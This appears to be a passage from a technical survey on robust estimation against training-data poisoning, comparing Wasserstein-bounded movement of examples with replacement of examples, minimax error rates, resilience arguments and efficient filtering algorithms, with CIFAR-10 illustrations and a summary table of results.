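Replacing a few training examples and moving many of them a short distance call for opposite remedies. Suppose a large set of values follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If an attacker replaces 1% of them with the value 1,000, the mean moves by 10 and the median by about 0.01. If the attacker may instead move any of the values, by an average of 0.01 across the whole set, the mean can't move by more than 0.01. But the median can move by 0.22, because the attacker only has to raise the 9% of values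 just above the old median to 0.22.

### What no method can undo

Shifting every example by ρ in one direction moves the mean by ρ. No attack with the same average movement can move the mean further, because the change in the mean is the average of the individual changes. No method can reliably reverse the shift either. If the observed data have mean 0, the clean mean could have been ρ, with every example shifted down, or −ρ, with every example shifted up. The observed data are the same in both cases, so any estimate is at least ρ away from one of the two possible means.

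Chao and Dobriban calculated the exact limit for a budget on the root-mean-square movement (W2). If n examples have d values each, with a standard deviation of about σ per value, the lowest worst-case squared error that any method can guarantee is

(ρ + σ√(d/n))²

The plain average of the observed examples achieves this for every ρ. With d = 1, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the typical error is 0.110 for 10,000 examples and 0.101 for a million, so collecting more data hardly helps. In the worst attack, the adversary checks which way the sample mean differs from the true mean, then pushes the examples further in that direction. An adversary who adds one fixed shift without looking at the sample does slightly less harm, with a squared error of ρ² + σ²d/n.

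The best method for clean data isn't always this robust. If values are spread evenly over an interval of known width, the best clean estimate of its centre is the midpoint between the smallest and largest values. With 1,000 values, its typical error is 0.0007 of the interval's width, compared with 0.009 for the mean. But the midpoint depends on only two examples, and an attacker can use the whole budget to move those two. Chao and Dobriban therefore switch to the mean once ρ exceeds roughly 1/n.

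Estimating a density, meaning how common examples are near a given point, is much harder in many dimensions. Dobriban (2025), in *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance*, worked out the optimal rate with crucial help from GPT-5 Pro, replacing looser bounds from the earlier paper. For a W1 budget and a density of smoothness s, the part of the squared error caused by the attack is of order

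ρ^( 2s / (s + 1 + d) )

With s = 2 and d = 1, this is proportional to ρ. With s = 2 and d = 26, the published estimate of CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension, halving the squared error would require a ρ about 150 times smaller. Ordinary smoothing achieves the optimal rate, as long as it averages over a wider neighbourhood when ρ is large.

### Why spread and slopes are harder

An attacker can distort the spread of the data more by concentrating the budget on a few examples, because variance depends on squared distances. *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (Pittas and Pensia, 2024) gives an example in which the attacker moves two of n examples in opposite directions, by ρn/2 each. The mean does not change, but the variance in that direction grows by about ρ²n/2. With 50,000 examples and ρ = 0.1, each of the two moves by 2,500, and a variance of 1 becomes about 251.

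A learner would easily spot those two examples, but an attacker can also hide values that are rare and plausible. Suppose one clean example in 1,000 has the value 10, and the attacker moves every such value to 0. The average movement is only 0.01, but the average square falls by 0.1. A learner who sees only the corrupted data cannot tell whether the clean data contained such values. Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how common extreme values are in clean data.

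Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, assume that in every direction the average k-th power of the values is at most σᵏ, for some k above 2. With enough data, the best achievable error in the second moment (the average square in each direction) is then of order

σ^(1 + 1/(k−1)) · ρ^(1 − 1/(k−1))

and never more than order σ². For σ = 1 and ρ = 0.01, ignoring constants, this gives 0.1 when k = 3, as in the example with hidden values. It gives 0.046 when k = 4 and approaches 0.01 as k grows.

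Fitting a line raises another difficulty, because the harm from a small shift in the inputs grows without limit as the true slope gets steeper. Suppose y is exactly 1,000 times x, and the attacker multiplies every x by 1.01. The fitted slope drops to about 990, and predictions from clean inputs are off by about 10 when x is 1. Zhu and colleagues therefore cap the length of the coefficient vector. With this cap and k = 3, the extra squared prediction error is at most a term proportional to √ρ plus one proportional to ρ².

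For regression, Chao and Dobriban show that ordinary least squares is exactly optimal for prediction at every value of ρ. But their attacker changes only the outcomes y, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who alters training images, which are inputs.

### Resilience

Zhu and colleagues derive their rates from a property they call generalised resilience. Clean data are resilient if a certain mild kind of change can't move the quantity of interest far. When the attacker replaces examples, the mild change is deletion. A distribution p has a resilient mean if

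‖E_r[X] − E_p[X]‖ ≤ τ for every r left after deleting a share ε of p

Suppose two resilient distributions differ in a share ε of their examples. Removing the examples they don't share leaves the same distribution r in both cases. By resilience, each original mean is within τ of the mean of r, so the two means are within 2τ of each other. A learner who finds a resilient distribution close to the observed data therefore knows that its mean is close to the true mean.

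Deletion doesn't suit an attacker who moves examples, so Zhu and colleagues use squeezing instead. Every example moves towards the average without passing it, and the mean distance moved is at most η. For the second moment, the value that moves towards its average is (v·x)², the squared length of an example along a direction v. The distribution p is resilient if

| E_p[(v·X)²] − E_r[(v·X)²] | ≤ τ for every direction v of length 1 and every squeezed version r

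The argument about a shared remainder still works when every example may have moved. Turning one distribution into another moves each example along a path. If we stop each example where its value is closest to the average, we get an intermediate distribution that we can reach from either original by moving values toward that average.

The estimator picks the resilient distribution nearest to the observed data. The clean distribution is resilient and lies within ρ of the observed data, so the chosen distribution must also lie within ρ of it. The chosen and clean distributions are therefore at most 2ρ apart, and if η is at least 2ρ, their second moments differ by at most 2τ.

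Kuhn and colleagues pointed out that the ordinary W1 distance converges extremely slowly with sample size in many dimensions. Zhu and colleagues replace it with a weaker distance that compares only the averages of linear functions and of functions such as max(0, v·x − a). The data their method needs then grows polynomially with the number of dimensions instead of exponentially.

### Computing the estimates

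Finding the nearest resilient distribution is usually too hard to compute in practice. For the second moment, Zhu and colleagues give a polynomial-time version, whose running time grows like a fixed power of the size of the data. It moves the observed examples by the smallest total distance that brings their fourth moments back under a cap. The method works if a sum-of-squares proof, a kind of algebraic proof, can certify the moment bound on the clean data. It also needs on the order of (d log d)² examples, where d is the number of values in each example. For CIFAR-10 pictures, d is 3,072, so the method needs roughly 600 million examples, ignoring constants.

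*Robust W-GAN-Based Estimation Under Wasserstein Contamination* (Liu and Loh, 2021) uses a Wasserstein GAN, which trains a generator of artificial examples against a critic network that learns to distinguish them from real ones. In the simplest case, the generator is a normal distribution with an unknown mean or covariance, and a cap on the critic's weights limits how steeply its output can change. The estimate is the mean or covariance that minimizes the difference the critic measures between the generated and observed data.

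For both quantities, the error is of order √(d/n) or ρ, whichever is larger, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The covariance error scales with ρ instead of √ρ because a normal distribution has few extreme values for an adversary to hide. The sampling part of the bound doubles with every layer in the critic, so in theory a single layer is best. However, Liu and Loh assume that training finds the optimal generator and critic, which nobody can guarantee.

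### Some examples replaced and the rest moved

An attacker who can both replace and move examples defeats each of the simple remedies. Replacing a single example can shift the mean by any amount. The fast algorithms that remove outliers need the other examples to have moderate variance, and two long moves are enough to violate that condition.

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, measure combined corruption with a distance that leaves out the share ε of the data that costs most to move:

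W^ε(P, Q) = min over P′ of W(P′, Q), where P′ differs from P in at most a share ε

The chosen model has the lowest worst-case loss over distributions that lie within this distance and have moderate covariance. If the clean data have a variance of at most 1 in every direction, the model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible by at most order K(ρ + √(dε)), where K is the Lipschitz constant of the best model's loss. For CIFAR-10 with 1% of the pictures replaced, √(dε) is about 5.5. The bound is tighter for models that use only a few linear features of the data.

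A year later, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024), in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, estimated the clean distribution itself. Their polynomial-time algorithm finds directions in which the variance is above 1 and filters out the examples responsible. Along any k directions, the estimate is within order √(kε) + ρ of the clean distribution, plus a sampling error. With k = 1, which covers the mean, and ε = 1%, the first term is 0.1. The guarantee requires at least on the order of d log(d)/ε examples, or about 2.5 million for CIFAR-10, and when k is large the sampling error shrinks very slowly as examples are added.

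Nietert and colleagues suspected that no fast algorithm could achieve the best possible error on data with few extreme values. Pittas and Pensia proved that one can, even against a stronger attacker. Their limit applies to the average movement in each direction separately:

(1/n) Σᵢ | v · (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) | ≤ ρ for every direction v of length 1

This allows much more movement in total. Suppose an attacker adds separate random noise of ±8/255 to every value in every CIFAR-10 image. Each image moves by 1.74 in l2, but the average movement in any one direction is about 0.03. If the attacker instead draws one noise pattern per class and adds it to every image in that class, the movement in the worst direction is about 0.55.

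These two attacks are equal in size under a norm bound, although Huang and colleagues found that only the shared patterns harm a network. Under the directional limit, the two attacks differ by a factor of nearly 20. Pittas and Pensia studied mean estimation rather than classification, so their theorem provides no defence against shared patterns, but it suggests a better way to measure them.

The proof shows that existing outlier-removal algorithms work against combined corruption with a change to one setting. These algorithms need the clean examples to be stable, meaning that removing any fraction ε of them changes the mean by at most δ and keeps the variance in every direction within δ²/ε of 1. A large part of the corrupted data is stable, even if the whole is not.

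The argument is simplest when the limit applies to total movement. If the average movement is 0.1, at most 1% of the examples can have moved by more than 10. The algorithms treat those examples as outliers. Without them, the average squared movement is at most about 10 × 0.1 = 1, which the algorithms can tolerate. Under the directional limit, the examples that moved furthest may differ from one direction to another, and the hard part of the proof is showing that discarding one small set works for every direction.

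The resulting error in the mean is of order δ + ρ, where δ depends on the clean data. Ignoring constants, for ε = 1%, δ is 0.1 if the variance is at most 1, about 0.03 if the variance is exactly 1 in every direction and the fourth moments are bounded, and about 0.02 if extreme values are as rare as in a normal distribution.

Two other methods run efficiently but assume that the attacker only replaces training examples. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, train linear models on data with a share ε replaced, and protect them against a Wasserstein shift at test time. The worst shift becomes a penalty on the size of the weights, as in the regularised regression that Farokhi studied. Their algorithm then uses outlier-resistant estimates in place of averages over the training inputs. The error is of order √ε, without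 the √d in the 2023 bound by Nietert and colleagues. Li and colleagues criticise that kind of bound because it depends on dimension even when ρ is 0.

In *Wasserstein Filtering*, Xu, Chen and Huang (2026) discard the share of examples whose removal changes the dataset's distribution most in W1. They prove that the exact version is optimal when the replacements are either far from the clean data or almost indistinguishable from them, and test approximate versions as a filter before training diffusion models. If the attacker has altered every picture, all the pictures that the filter keeps will be altered ones.

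| Work | What the attacker may do | Quantity estimated | Order of the error, apart from sampling | Polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and Dobriban | Move all examples | Mean | ρ | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Move all examples | Second moment | ρ^(1 − 1/(k−1)) | With sum-of-squares certificates |
| Liu and Loh | Move all examples | Mean or covariance of normal data | ρ | Not proved |
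| Nietert and colleagues, 2024 | Replace some, move the rest | Distribution along k directions | √(kε) + ρ | Yes |
| Pittas and Pensia | Replace some, move the rest, with a limit per direction | Mean | δ + ρ | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Replace some examples | Linear model | √ε | Yes |

### Pictures and perceptual distances

These guarantees concern means, covariances, densities and linear models, and they assume bounded moments, stability or a known family of distributions. None covers a deep image classifier. Almost all measure movement by Euclidean distance, but Dobriban's density result holds for any ℓq norm, including l-infinity.

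An error in an estimated mean may matter little to a classifier, even if no method can remove it. If an attacker adds one pattern of l2 size 1.74 to every picture in a class, the class's average picture moves by 1.74, and in the worst case no estimator can correct the shift. But in experiments by Tao and colleagues, adversarial training recovered most of the accuracy lost to such patterns, because a network can tell cats from trucks without an exact estimate of the average cat picture.

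None of these papers gives a rate for SSIM or LPIPS. Zhu and colleagues note that many of their results extend to Wasserstein distances over any metric space. Their estimator relies on the triangle inequality, which holds for Laidlaw and colleagues' version of LPIPS but not for DSSIM.

That version of LPIPS is a Euclidean distance between activations, so the simplest result applies directly. A learner could run every picture through a fixed network trained on clean data and average the activations for each class. If the pictures in a class have moved by at most 0.5 in LPIPS on average, the class's average activations have moved by at most 0.5. An attacker could still make the averages of two classes coincide if they started less than 1 apart.
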